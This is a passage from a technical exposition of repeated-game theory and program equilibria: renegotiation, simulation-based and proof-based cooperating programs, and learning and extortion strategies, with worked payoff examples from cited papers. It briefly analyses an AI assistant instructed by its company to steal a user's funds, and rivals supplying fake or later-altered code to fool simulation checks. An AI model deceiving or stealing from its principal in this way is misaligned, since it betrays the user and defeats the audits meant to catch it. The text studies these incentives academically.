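A longer penance is a stronger deterrent, but the offender is also more tempted to refuse it:

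| Rounds of penance | Offender accepts if d is at least | Penance deters defection if d is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Two rounds of penance are therefore enough when d is at least about 0.58. A penance of random length extends this down to d = 1/2. At that value, a fair coin that both players can see decides after each round of penance whether it is over. The offender then expects a total of 2 whether it accepts or refuses the penance. A player who defects from cooperation therefore expects 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, the same as from continuing to cooperate. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in their reply *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, confirm the general result that cooperation in this game can be renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it can be subgame perfect.

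Penance resembles tit-for-tat, except that the players keep track of who is at fault, so an accidental defection leads to one retaliation instead of an endless exchange. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, looked for it in data from a laboratory experiment in which a computer sometimes reversed the subjects' moves. In the version with the largest gains from cooperation and an error rate of 1/8, they calculated that two players using penance would expect a total of 38.8, compared with 30.6 for tit-for-tat and 19.6 for grim trigger. Without errors, all three strategies would yield 48.

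When Bigoni and colleagues added penance to the list of strategies that might explain each subject's moves, it accounted for 17% of subjects in the version without errors and 7% to 15% in the others. Tit-for-tat's share fell to zero in four of the six versions. These estimates depend heavily on which strategies are listed, because different strategies often make the same moves. With a shorter list, tit-for-tat's share was between 14% and 31%.

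Farrell and Maskin require a pair of moves that holds the offender below its normal payoff, even if it responds as well as it can, while the punisher gets at least its own normal payoff. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the offender can cooperate while the punisher defects. Against defection the offender can get at most 1, and the punisher gets 5. It is harder for two firms that compete on price, because an offender can slightly undercut any price at which the punisher makes money. The firms can share the full monopoly profit only if neither gets much less than a third of it. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no suitable punishment exists, and the players get only what they would in a single game.

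Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The thresholds for penance don't depend on that proof.

### Who offers a fresh start, and who believes it

The argument for cancelling grim trigger's punishment undermines itself. A fresh start is worth 30 only if the players then cooperate, but by cancelling the punishment they have shown that they forgive breaches. If they will always forgive, cooperation is not an equilibrium, and the offer to return to it is worth no more than the punishment, so they have no reason to cancel.

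Farrell and Maskin argue, conversely, that players who thought cooperation was sustainable before the breach have no obvious reason to think otherwise afterwards, since the remaining game is the same. Grim trigger is vulnerable to both arguments because it requires players to believe that cooperation is sustainable until the first defection and never again. With penance, they can believe it is sustainable throughout.

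In practice, a defection may also reveal that the rival is running a different program from the one the victim expected, and a fresh start with that program could be worth much less than 30. In these models, the victim learns nothing from a defection because the players are assumed to know each other's strategies and payoffs.

Experimental evidence suggests that people see a downside to renegotiating a deal, even if it could improve the terms. In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang had subjects make promises in a game based on trust. Many didn't renegotiate even when they had no strategic reason to hold back. Those who renegotiated successfully became more trustworthy. This is some reason to believe that players who agree to a fresh start will honor it, though the evidence comes from a different game.

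One player also has to propose the fresh start, and the other has to accept it. *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2017) adds this step to the game. After each round, one player may get to propose a new way to continue, which the other accepts or rejects. The players must carry out any proposal they accept, so they can't dismiss proposals as empty talk. But how they play after a rejection can depend on who made the proposal.

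This can keep a bad arrangement in place. Suppose two very patient players cooperate only half the time and average 2 a round each. Player 1 could propose steady cooperation, which would give each player 3, but a rejection would lead to an unequal agreement in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 does so half the time. Player 1 would then average 1.5 and player 2 would average 4. Player 2 would reject the proposal, since 4 is more than 3. Player 1 foresees this and doesn't make the proposal, since 1.5 is less than 2. Player 2 doesn't propose steady cooperation either, because a rejection by player 1 would lead to the same unequal agreement with the roles reversed.

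A proposal to abolish the rule is also a proposal, so the players can deter it in the same way. In an earlier paper, *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2014), Safronov and Strulovici compare the rule to rewarding an official who refuses a bribe and exposes the person who offered it.

They prove that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the folk theorem still holds for very patient players under this kind of renegotiation. Renegotiation rules out more when the players' interests agree. If one outcome is best for both players, nothing can reward either of them for rejecting a proposal to move there, so they accept it. Weak renegotiation-proofness can therefore exclude too much, because it assumes that players will propose and accept every mutual improvement.

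In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) describes later work with Strulovici that assumes the opposite, that players return to efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to talk. A cartel that punishes price cuts with a price war then has to use the shortest war that still deters cheating. Even this assumption changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players don't need a punishment that hurts both.

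### Renegotiating with oneself

A single player can face the same problem if its preferences change predictably over time. Suppose a player can work each day, which lowers its payoff by 4 that day and raises it by 6 the next. It uses d = 0.9 but also halves the value of everything after today. Working today is then worth −4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = −1.3, so it would rather rest. Yet it wants to work on every later day, because it halves both the loss and the gain from working then. Tomorrow, it will again want to put work off until the next day.

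The player might try a grim trigger against itself, under which it works every day but never works again after a single day off. If it believed this threat, it would keep working, because working forever is worth 5 to it and giving up is worth 0. But after a day off it would face the same choice between 5 and 0, and would go back to work. Foreseeing this, it values a day off followed by steady work at 6.3, which is more than 5, so it rests today. Tomorrow it will rest again for the same reason.

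A better plan is to follow any unplanned day off with exactly three more days of rest. An unplanned day off is then worth 4.6, less than the 5 from working, so the player keeps working. Once the rest has begun, the player doesn't want to shorten it. On the first of the three days, finishing the rest is worth 5.1, while going straight back to work is worth 5. On the second and third days, finishing is worth even more. The player would like its later self to return to work early, but that later self would refuse.

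Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, study this problem for a dynasty in which each generation chooses for itself but cares about its successors. A plan is revision-proof if no group of generations would jointly depart from it. This excludes plans that rely on reverting to something worse than an available alternative. But Ales and Sleet find that, in an important class of games, carefully choosing what happens after a deviation can make many, and sometimes all, subgame perfect paths revision-proof.

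*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) applies Farrell and Maskin's idea to a planner who decides how much an economy saves. It rules out policies that leave the economy with too little capital, because the planner's distant future selves would all agree to save slightly more. A player with an ordinary discount factor acting alone doesn't have this problem, since it ranks the remaining plans the same way tomorrow as today.

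### Would a program that cannot renegotiate do better?

In Ray's game, the answer is yes. If player 1 submits a program that is certain to play C after a deviation, player 2's best reply is also C, and both players get 7 instead of 6. Only one program needs to be frozen, as long as the other player knows this from the outset, because a fresh start requires both players.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same inability helps little, because penance can sustain cooperation wherever grim trigger can, and it may do a lot of harm. If a frozen grim trigger program defects once by accident at d = 0.9, both players' totals fall from 30 to 10, whereas under penance the offender's total falls by 3 and the victim's rises by 2. A designer can therefore write penance into the program from the start, so that the players have nothing to renegotiate.

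Renegotiation can also help programs that read each other before a single game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives each program a default and a renegotiation routine. The programs first work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both routines return the same improvement, they play that instead. Otherwise they play their defaults.

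In one example, two assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives their owners payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, slot 3 gives 1 each, and disagreement gives both 0. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, both owners get 0. If the assistants have matching routines, they can move to slot 3 instead. Similarly, two copies of CliqueBot that differ by a stray space could turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation, as long as each could still identify the other's routine.

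This kind of renegotiation happens before anyone moves. A program that defects by default gets 3 from the improved outcome, whereas a player forgiven in a repeated game has already collected 5. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who choose their programs separately lose nothing by including some renegotiation routine, provided they are certain that rivals won't punish them for it. A program without the routine could do better against a rival that demands more from any program willing to renegotiate.

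## Judging a change by how rivals will answer it

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Holding rivals' strategies fixed makes sense if they can't respond before the payoffs arrive. If they can, a player has to forecast what they will do, and a change that looks profitable against their current strategies may turn out to be a mistake.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are cooperating and player 1 is considering defecting. Player 2 will see what player 1 decides and can then change its own move. Only the final moves count. Player 1's payoff depends on how player 2 responds:

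| Player 2's response | Player 1 cooperates | Player 1 defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 3 | 5 | Defect |
| Switches to its best reply | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Copies player 1's move | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

The first row is the Nash test. The second shows that expecting a response isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A rival that always switches to its best reply will defect whatever player 1 does, so player 1 should defect too. Even if player 1 changes nothing, its payoff will drop from 3 to 0 when this rival defects. Cooperating is better only in the third row, where player 2 cooperates if and only if player 1 does.

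In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a chain of best replies soon ends at mutual defection, but in matching pennies it never ends. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails, player 2 by going back to heads, and player 1 by going back to heads, which returns them to the start. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities, which gives each an average payoff of 0.

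Looking further ahead doesn't help here. Player 2's first switch raises its payoff from −1 to 1, player 1's response lowers it to −1 again, and player 2's next switch restores it to 1. Each extra step changes whether the first switch looks worthwhile, so the answer depends on which player changes last.

Chains can also cycle in games with stable outcomes if the players revise at the same time. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 100, 90, 80 and 20, each player's best reply is to match the other. If one is playing *a* and the other *b*, and both switch at once, they remain mismatched and keep swapping. If they take turns, the first switch makes them match, and the cycle ends.

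### Metagames

In the 1960s Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote about CliqueBot) proposed treating responses as strategies. *Observable Actions* (Ishii 2012) describes how this works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first "metagame", player 1 chooses a move and player 2 chooses one of four policies, each of which gives a response to each of player 1's two moves. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

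| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Cooperation is not yet an equilibrium. If player 1 cooperates and player 2 copies, player 2 can get 5 instead of 3 by switching to constant defection, because player 1 would still cooperate.

The second metagame gives player 1 policies too. Each one specifies a move against each of player 2's four policies, so there are 2⁴ = 16. Suppose player 1 cooperates if player 2 copies and defects against the other three policies. Player 2 then gets 3 from copying, 1 from always defecting and 0 from either of the others, so it copies. Against a copier, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it can't gain by changing its policy either. These policies are therefore an equilibrium in which both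 players cooperate.

If the players don't randomise, there are two other equilibria. One is the same except that player 1 also cooperates with a rival that always cooperates. In the other, player 1 defects against all four policies and player 2 always defects. Nigel Howard chose cooperation as the solution because nobody prefers mutual defection. Ishii objects that players can get stuck in an equilibrium they all dislike, as happens in coordination games.

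A better argument for cooperation in this case is that mutual defection isn't subgame perfect. That equilibrium requires player 1 to defect even against a copier, which would give player 1 a payoff of 1 instead of 3. If player 1 sees player 2's policy before moving, it will cooperate with a copier, and player 2 can foresee this and choose to copy.

A more serious objection is that the solution depends on player 2 being committed to its policy. Player 1 needs no commitment, because its policy is the best reply to each of player 2's policies. But player 2's policy is to cooperate after player 1 has cooperated, even though defecting would raise its payoff from 3 to 5. The metagame assumes that player 2 can't drop the policy at that point. If it could, player 1 would have no reason to cooperate. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called the solution "descriptive, not normative", so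 he did not mean it as advice to a player who lacks such a commitment.

Ishii also asks why the construction should stop after two layers. In a third layer, player 2 could respond to player 1's 16 policies, which would take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies. Adding layers never puts the players in equal positions, because responding to n policies in every possible way takes 2ⁿ policies, which is always more than n.

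The metagame stops the cycle of responses only by stipulating who responds last, and in matching pennies that order decides who wins. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so it wins every time by doing the opposite of player 1. Player 1 still loses when given its 16 policies, because player 2's policy responds to the move that player 1 finally makes. If player 1 responded to player 2's move instead, it would win every time by copying it.

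Ishii's own model treats the players alike. Each has a plan for responding to the other's move and a belief about what that move is, and the model allows a pair of strategies only if both beliefs are true. Two copiers can then both cooperate or both defect, depending on what they believe. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player that switches to defection makes the copier defect too and gets 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as is every other outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself with a single move.

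### Running the rival's program

Policies like these can exist as computer programs. J. V. Howard imagined a program on a fast computer that always has time to work out what a slower program will do, and then makes the same move. A slow program that can read the fast one gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so its programmer should make it cooperate. If the fast program instead used its forecast to choose its best reply, it would always defect, and the slow program would have no reason to cooperate.

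Howard also considered programs that run the rival's code for at most N steps, copy the result if there is one, and otherwise defect. For any such program, another with a larger N can predict its move, so no program can predict all the others.

Two programs that try to run each other without any limit never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small random chance of stopping:

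```
GroundedFairBot(rival's code):
    with probability e:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the rival's program against GroundedFairBot
        make the same move
```

Suppose two copies play each other. The first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on, but each run has a chance e of ending the chain. Let N be the average number of runs in a chain, counting the outermost program. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − e it starts another chain of the same average length:

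N = 1 + (1 − e)N, so N = 1/e.

With e = 0.1, there are ten runs on average. The innermost run cooperates and every other run copies the one inside it, so the two programs always cooperate, however small e is.

For this to be an equilibrium, no other program may do better against GroundedFairBot. Suppose a rival defects with probability q each time it runs. GroundedFairBot then defects with probability (1 − e)q, because it must both run the rival and see it defect. The run it sees and the run that counts are separate, so the rival's average payoff is

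3 + q(3e − 1) − (1 − e)q².

If q is small, the last term hardly matters and the rival gains only if 3e − 1 is positive, so the two programs are in equilibrium when e is at most 1/3. Each rare defection gives the rival an extra 2, but a program that defects this often also makes GroundedFairBot defect almost as often, and the rival loses 3 each time that happens. The rival therefore doesn't gain if 2 ≤ 3(1 − e), which is the same condition.

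A program that always defects gets 1 + 4e, so e ≤ 1/2 is enough to deter it. Occasional defection is harder to deter:

| e | Average runs between two copies | Payoff from defecting a sixth of the time | Payoff from defecting half the time | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.86 | 2.43 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.12 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit-for-tat, with the simulated run in place of the previous round. The thresholds match if 1 − e replaces the discount factor d. Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium against itself when d is at least 2/3, though a d of at least 1/2 is enough to deter constant defection. The thresholds depend on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, so a defection gains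 only 1. GroundedFairBot can then stop simulating up to two-thirds of the time.

Unlike CliqueBot, GroundedFairBot doesn't depend on how the rival's code is written. It only needs to run the code, so it can play against a large neural network that nobody knows how to analyse.

### More players and other games

With three players, GroundedFairBot's simulations may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers programs that either stop at once or run both of their rivals. If the probability of stopping at once is e = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the chance that the process ever ends is at most 1/9.

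A program could instead pick one rival at random to simulate. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program that sees a defection can punish everyone by defecting. It fails if the punishment has to target the right player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can punish player 2 only by transferring 3 units of payoff from player 2 to player 3, and can punish player 3 only by transferring 3 units the other way. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have been responding to a defection by player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

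The programs decide the depth of the simulation in advance. They share a list of random numbers, and each finds its depth by counting the numbers before the first one below a threshold e. Each program then runs all the programs, including itself, with some entries removed from the start of the list, so that every simulated program finds a smaller depth. Because the depth keeps shrinking, the process must end. This method also lets the programs look back over several earlier steps instead of just one. Many of the runs repeat each other, so the programs have to store results to keep the average running time finite.

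With a shared list, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat point, including payoffs that require the players to randomise together. Without a shared list, the players must randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for this case, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move.

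Some outcomes are impossible without shared randomness, even for more general programs that use their rivals' code only by running it. These programs must also halt whatever moves they see, so they can't punish a rival by running forever. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a game about three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. The other two can deter pirate 1 from defecting only by both hiring lawyers, because defecting in return would still leave pirate 1 with 14.

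Each program has some depth, which is the number of layers of simulation below it. A program can notice a rival's defection only at a greater depth than the one where it happens. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects at depth t and beyond. Let s be the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 gains 4 when it defects and pirate 2 misses it, and loses 1 whenever both others hire lawyers. To deter pirate 1, they need at least

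3(1 − s) ≤ s, so s ≥ 3/4.

Pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth t + 1 at least three-quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect from that depth on, and by the same reasoning pirate 1's program would have to reach depth t + 2 at least three-quarters of the time. This contradicts the choice of t, so the pirates can't sustain cooperation with certainty.

Programs sometimes do better if only one of them simulates the other. In another example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, player 2 can raise its average payoff from $2 to $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time. If player 1 runs the program twice and requires both runs to return $4, player 2 can't gain by keeping everything, however rarely it does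 so. Player 2's program can return $4 without simulating player 1, so the two programs don't end up simulating each other forever.

### When simulation has a price

A player may prefer to guess its rival's move if running the rival's program reduces its own payoff. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn the other's actual move, including the result of any randomising, and then pick its best reply.

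In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company each gain 25, in thousands of dollars. If the company has instructed it to steal, she loses 100 and the company gains 150. She can also refuse, which gives both 0. Without simulation she refuses, because the company would steal. If she can pay 7 to simulate the assistant, there is another equilibrium:

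- The company steals 7% of the time.
- Alice simulates five-sixths of the time and trusts the company blindly otherwise.

She gets 16.25 on average whether she trusts blindly (0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100) or simulates (0.93 × 25 − 7). The company averages 25 whether it is honest or steals, because it can steal only in the one-sixth of cases where she doesn't check. She and the company are both better off than if she refuses.

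If simulation costs 1 instead of 7, the company steals 1% of the time, but Alice still simulates five-sixths of the time. She has to simulate just often enough to make the company indifferent between honesty and theft, and the company's payoffs don't depend on her costs.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to an outcome better for both players, simulation makes such an outcome possible, provided it takes little from the simulator's payoff. The result requires that both players do better if the simulated player commits to its best move in advance than in any ordinary equilibrium, and that ties between best replies don't matter. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet these conditions, because the simulator's best reply is to defect whatever it learns. The rival therefore defects too, and the simulator gains nothing by simulating.

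In matching pennies, simulation lets player 1 match every time, for a payoff of 1 − c instead of the usual 0, while player 2 always loses. Kovařík and colleagues show that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never helps the simulated player or hurts the simulator.

In other games it can hurt the simulator, even if it is free and optional:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
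|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

L is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 chooses D and gets 2. If player 1 can simulate player 2, then player 2 can commit to a move, because player 1 will see it before replying. This creates a second equilibrium in which player 2 plays R and player 1 replies with U, so player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2.

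Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two players can start a business that earns each of them 100. Player 2 will keep its share in a password-protected account, and player 1 could try to guess the password. A wrong guess costs player 1 far more than the theft would bring in, so without simulation it doesn't try. With cheap simulation, player 1 could learn the password and take the money. Player 2 foresees this and refuses to start the business. In another example, both players benefit only if simulation has a moderate price, because each would refuse to play if the other had too much advantage.

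### Simulations that both players watch

Suppose two players watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it for real. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that the simulation doesn't help them cooperate if the simulated players don't get a simulation of their own. Players who have just watched one know that they are real and that no further game will follow, so they defect.

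The result changes if the simulated players also watch a simulation, whose players watch another, and so on. The device refuses each request for a simulation with probability p, so that the chain ends. Only the real players' moves count, but players who have watched a simulation now can't tell whether they are real or inside someone else's simulation.

The deepest pair acts first, without having seen anything, like players in the first round of a repeated game. The next pair sees what the deepest pair did, and so on up to the real players, who see everything. Whenever the process reaches a pair, that pair is the real one with probability p. Suppose the players use grim trigger, and one considers being the first to defect. It gets 5 if it is real. If not, every later pair defects, including the real one, and it gets 1. Cooperation is at least as good when

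3 ≥ 5p + (1 − p), or p ≤ 1/2.

This is the usual condition for grim trigger, with 1 − p in place of the discount factor. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the whole game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, so the folk theorems apply, and these allow unfair equilibria. For instance, one player could demand to exploit the other whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

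GroundedFairBot can't use grim trigger, because it sees only one earlier move by its rival and has to respond to that. Players have more options when they all see the same full history. Cooper and colleagues' shared list of random numbers has much the same effect without a central device, because it lets each program reconstruct the history.

### Forecasting by proof

A program can also look for a proof of what its rival will do. FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its rival will cooperate, avoids the regress because it doesn't have to run the rival. A real program has to limit its search, so DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks only for proofs of at most k characters. Two copies of DupocBot still cooperate if k is large enough.

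FairBot gives up a payoff of 2 whenever it meets a program that always cooperates, since it could safely defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduces PrudentBot, which avoids this loss by cooperating only if it can prove both that the rival will cooperate with it and that the rival would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

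The second proof needs a slightly stronger logical system than the first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that FairBot's logical system is consistent, which the system can't prove about itself.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that programs that simulate and programs that search for proofs can cooperate with each other. GroundedFairBot cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise copies its rival's move, so it cooperates if DupocBot does. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that GroundedFairBot will. These facts have the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the proof exists and both cooperate. GroundedFairBot defects against a constant defector with a probability of only 1 − e, so PrudentBot needs a small change to accept such rivals.

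CupodBot is DupocBot with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout its code, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its rival will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the open problem of what happens when the two meet. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs' searches must either both succeed or both fail.

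If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect because of the proof it had found. The system proves only true statements, so this can't happen. Both searches therefore fail, and both programs follow their defaults. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every limit k that both programs share, and Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean. CupodBot loses because no proof that DupocBot defects is short enough for it to find, even though DupocBot does defect.

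### Rivals that can still revise

Running or analysing a rival's program predicts what that program will do, but the rival may have replaced it by the time the rival moves. GroundedFairBot is as vulnerable to a late edit as CliqueBot. Kovařík and colleagues mention in their study of costly simulation that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it.

Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which each player can always produce any move it likes by installing a program that its rival can't distinguish from the original. They prove that if the players don't randomise over programs, the outcomes that program equilibria can support are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

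To predict the move of a player that may revise its program, a rival has to run that player's revision rule as well as its current program. Suppose player 2's program currently cooperates, and its revision rule either keeps that program or replaces it with one that always defects, depending on which would get the higher payoff against player 1's program. If player 1's program checks only player 2's current program, it will cooperate whether or not player 2 switches. Defecting would then get player 2 a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for keeping the program, so the rule installs the defector. But if player 1's program also runs the rule and copies the move of whichever program the rule selects, defecting would get player 2 only 1. Keeping the current program is then better for player 2, and both players can get 3.

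The rule has to predict what player 1's program will do, while that program is predicting what the rule will do. This is the same regress as before, with a revision rule in place of a program, and a random chance of stopping can again end it. If player 1 can read and run the whole rule, the rule and the program it installs amount to one larger program, so the limit of 1/3 on e still applies.

But a revision rule is often harder to run than a program. It may depend on information that player 2 will receive only after player 1 has made its forecast. Player 1 can then at best work out what the rule would do with each possible piece of information. If player 2 learns by small numerical adjustments, player 1 may be able to calculate the next adjustment directly, but a rule that writes entirely new programs may not allow this. If player 1 can revise too, player 2's rule has to forecast player 1's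 revision rule as well as its current program.

A revision rule may also take too long for rivals to run. If player 1 uses a program like J. V. Howard's, which defects if it hasn't finished after N steps, a rule that needs more steps will lead to defection even if it would have ended in cooperation. A player that wants its rivals to cooperate therefore has a reason to choose a revision rule they can run within their step limits.

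## Players that learn and players that anticipate learning

Many machine learning methods represent a strategy as a set of numbers, such as the probability of cooperating after each outcome, and repeatedly adjust each number slightly in the direction that raises the learner's payoff. A rival who can predict the next adjustment can also choose its behaviour to influence it.

A naive learner improves its strategy as if the other players' strategies would stay fixed. In effect, it repeatedly applies the Nash test in small steps.

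### Two naive learners

Suppose each player cooperates with a fixed probability in every round, whatever happened before. Call this probability p for player 1 and q for player 2. Player 1's average payoff is

1 − p + 4q − pq.

As p rises, player 1's payoff changes at a rate of −(1 + q), which is negative for every q. Player 1 therefore lowers p, player 2 lowers q for the same reason, and both end up defecting. If both start at 0.5, lowering p by 0.01 raises player 1's payoff by 0.015, but lowering q by the same amount reduces it by 0.035, so each player loses more from the other's learning than it gains from its own.

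Memory could change this, because a player could then reward its rival for cooperating. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 0.5 + r/2 after player 2 has cooperated, and 0.5 − r/2 after player 2 has defected. With r = 0 player 1 ignores its rival, and with r = 1 it plays tit-for-tat. If player 2 cooperates half the time, its long-run average payoff changes with q at a rate of

3.5r − 1.5.

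This is positive when r is above 3/7, or about 0.43, so a naive learner will learn to cooperate if its rival is responsive enough. But two learners that start with random strategies usually aren't that responsive. Player 1 also has no immediate incentive to become more responsive. While player 2 cooperates half the time, player 1 also cooperates half the time, whatever the value of r, so its current payoff doesn't depend on r.

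### A fixed strategy that profits from learning

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that turn a rival's learning to their user's advantage. They use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player's score is its average payoff per round over a long game. In one example, player 1 looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

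| Previous round | Probability that player 1 cooperates | Change from player 1's previous move | (Player 1's payoff − 1) − 3 × (player 2's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only player 1 cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only player 2 cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game player 1's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero. Each is exactly 1/26 of the number in the last column, so that column must average zero too. Whatever player 2 does, therefore,

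player 1's score − 1 = 3 × (player 2's score − 1).

Press and Dyson call this extortion, and the 3 is the extortion factor. (Their own proof makes a certain determinant equal zero, hence the name zero-determinant strategies.) The more player 2 cooperates, the better both do, but player 1 gains three times as much:

| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's score | Player 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
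| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A naive learner in player 2's position ends up in the bottom row. Press and Dyson tested this with an extortion factor of 5 and a rival that started from constant defection and made small changes that raised its own score. They tried many versions of the rival, which differed in how easily it could change each part of its strategy. Every version reached full cooperation, where player 1 gets 3.94 and player 2 gets 1.59, though they did not prove that this always happens.

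Neither a longer memory nor quick changes of strategy help player 2, because the relation holds against every possible sequence of moves. As the extortion factor rises, player 2's best score falls towards 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Player 2 then has less reason to cooperate, which limits how far player 1 can usefully raise the factor. Strategies with a factor of 1, such as tit-for-tat, give both players the same score.

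A related strategy fixes the rival's score. If player 1 cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the four situations above, player 2 averages 2 points whatever it does. With other probabilities, player 1 can fix player 2's average at any value from 1 to 3, though it can't fix its own. By slowly raising and lowering that value, player 1 could reward a learner for any behaviour, such as an arbitrary pattern in the learner's last thousand moves.

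### Refusing to be extorted

Press and Dyson distinguish a player that only improves its own score from one with a "theory of mind", which recognises that the extorter may also change its strategy. The latter can instead refuse to cooperate until the terms improve.

This makes the encounter an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. With an extortion factor of 3, constant defection costs player 2 about 0.91 a round compared with giving in, and costs player 1 about 2.73. Suppose player 1 would give way after n rounds and cooperate on equal terms from then on. With a discount factor d, holding out is worthwhile for player 2 if

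1 + 2dⁿ ≥ 1.91.

At d = 0.9, player 2 can afford to hold out for up to seven rounds.

Refusing extortion is pointless if player 1 can no longer change its strategy. Press and Dyson describe an extorter who has fixed the strategy and "gone to lunch", so player 2 can't persuade it to change. The threat is a commitment made through code, so player 2 needs to know whether player 1's program can still change.

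Experiments with people fit this account. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) paired human subjects with computer programs. Extorting programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. Over half the extorting programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, probably because people saw no point in punishing a program, although the subjects may also have cared less about fairness when no other person benefited.

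If the extorter is the one who keeps learning, a rival with a fixed strategy can push it towards fairness. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) studies such "unbending" strategies. For example, player 2 could always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperate 30% of the time after being exploited, 80% after exploiting player 1 and 20% after mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, this keeps player 2's score twice as far below 3 as player 1's. The two scores then depend on player 1's extortion factor:

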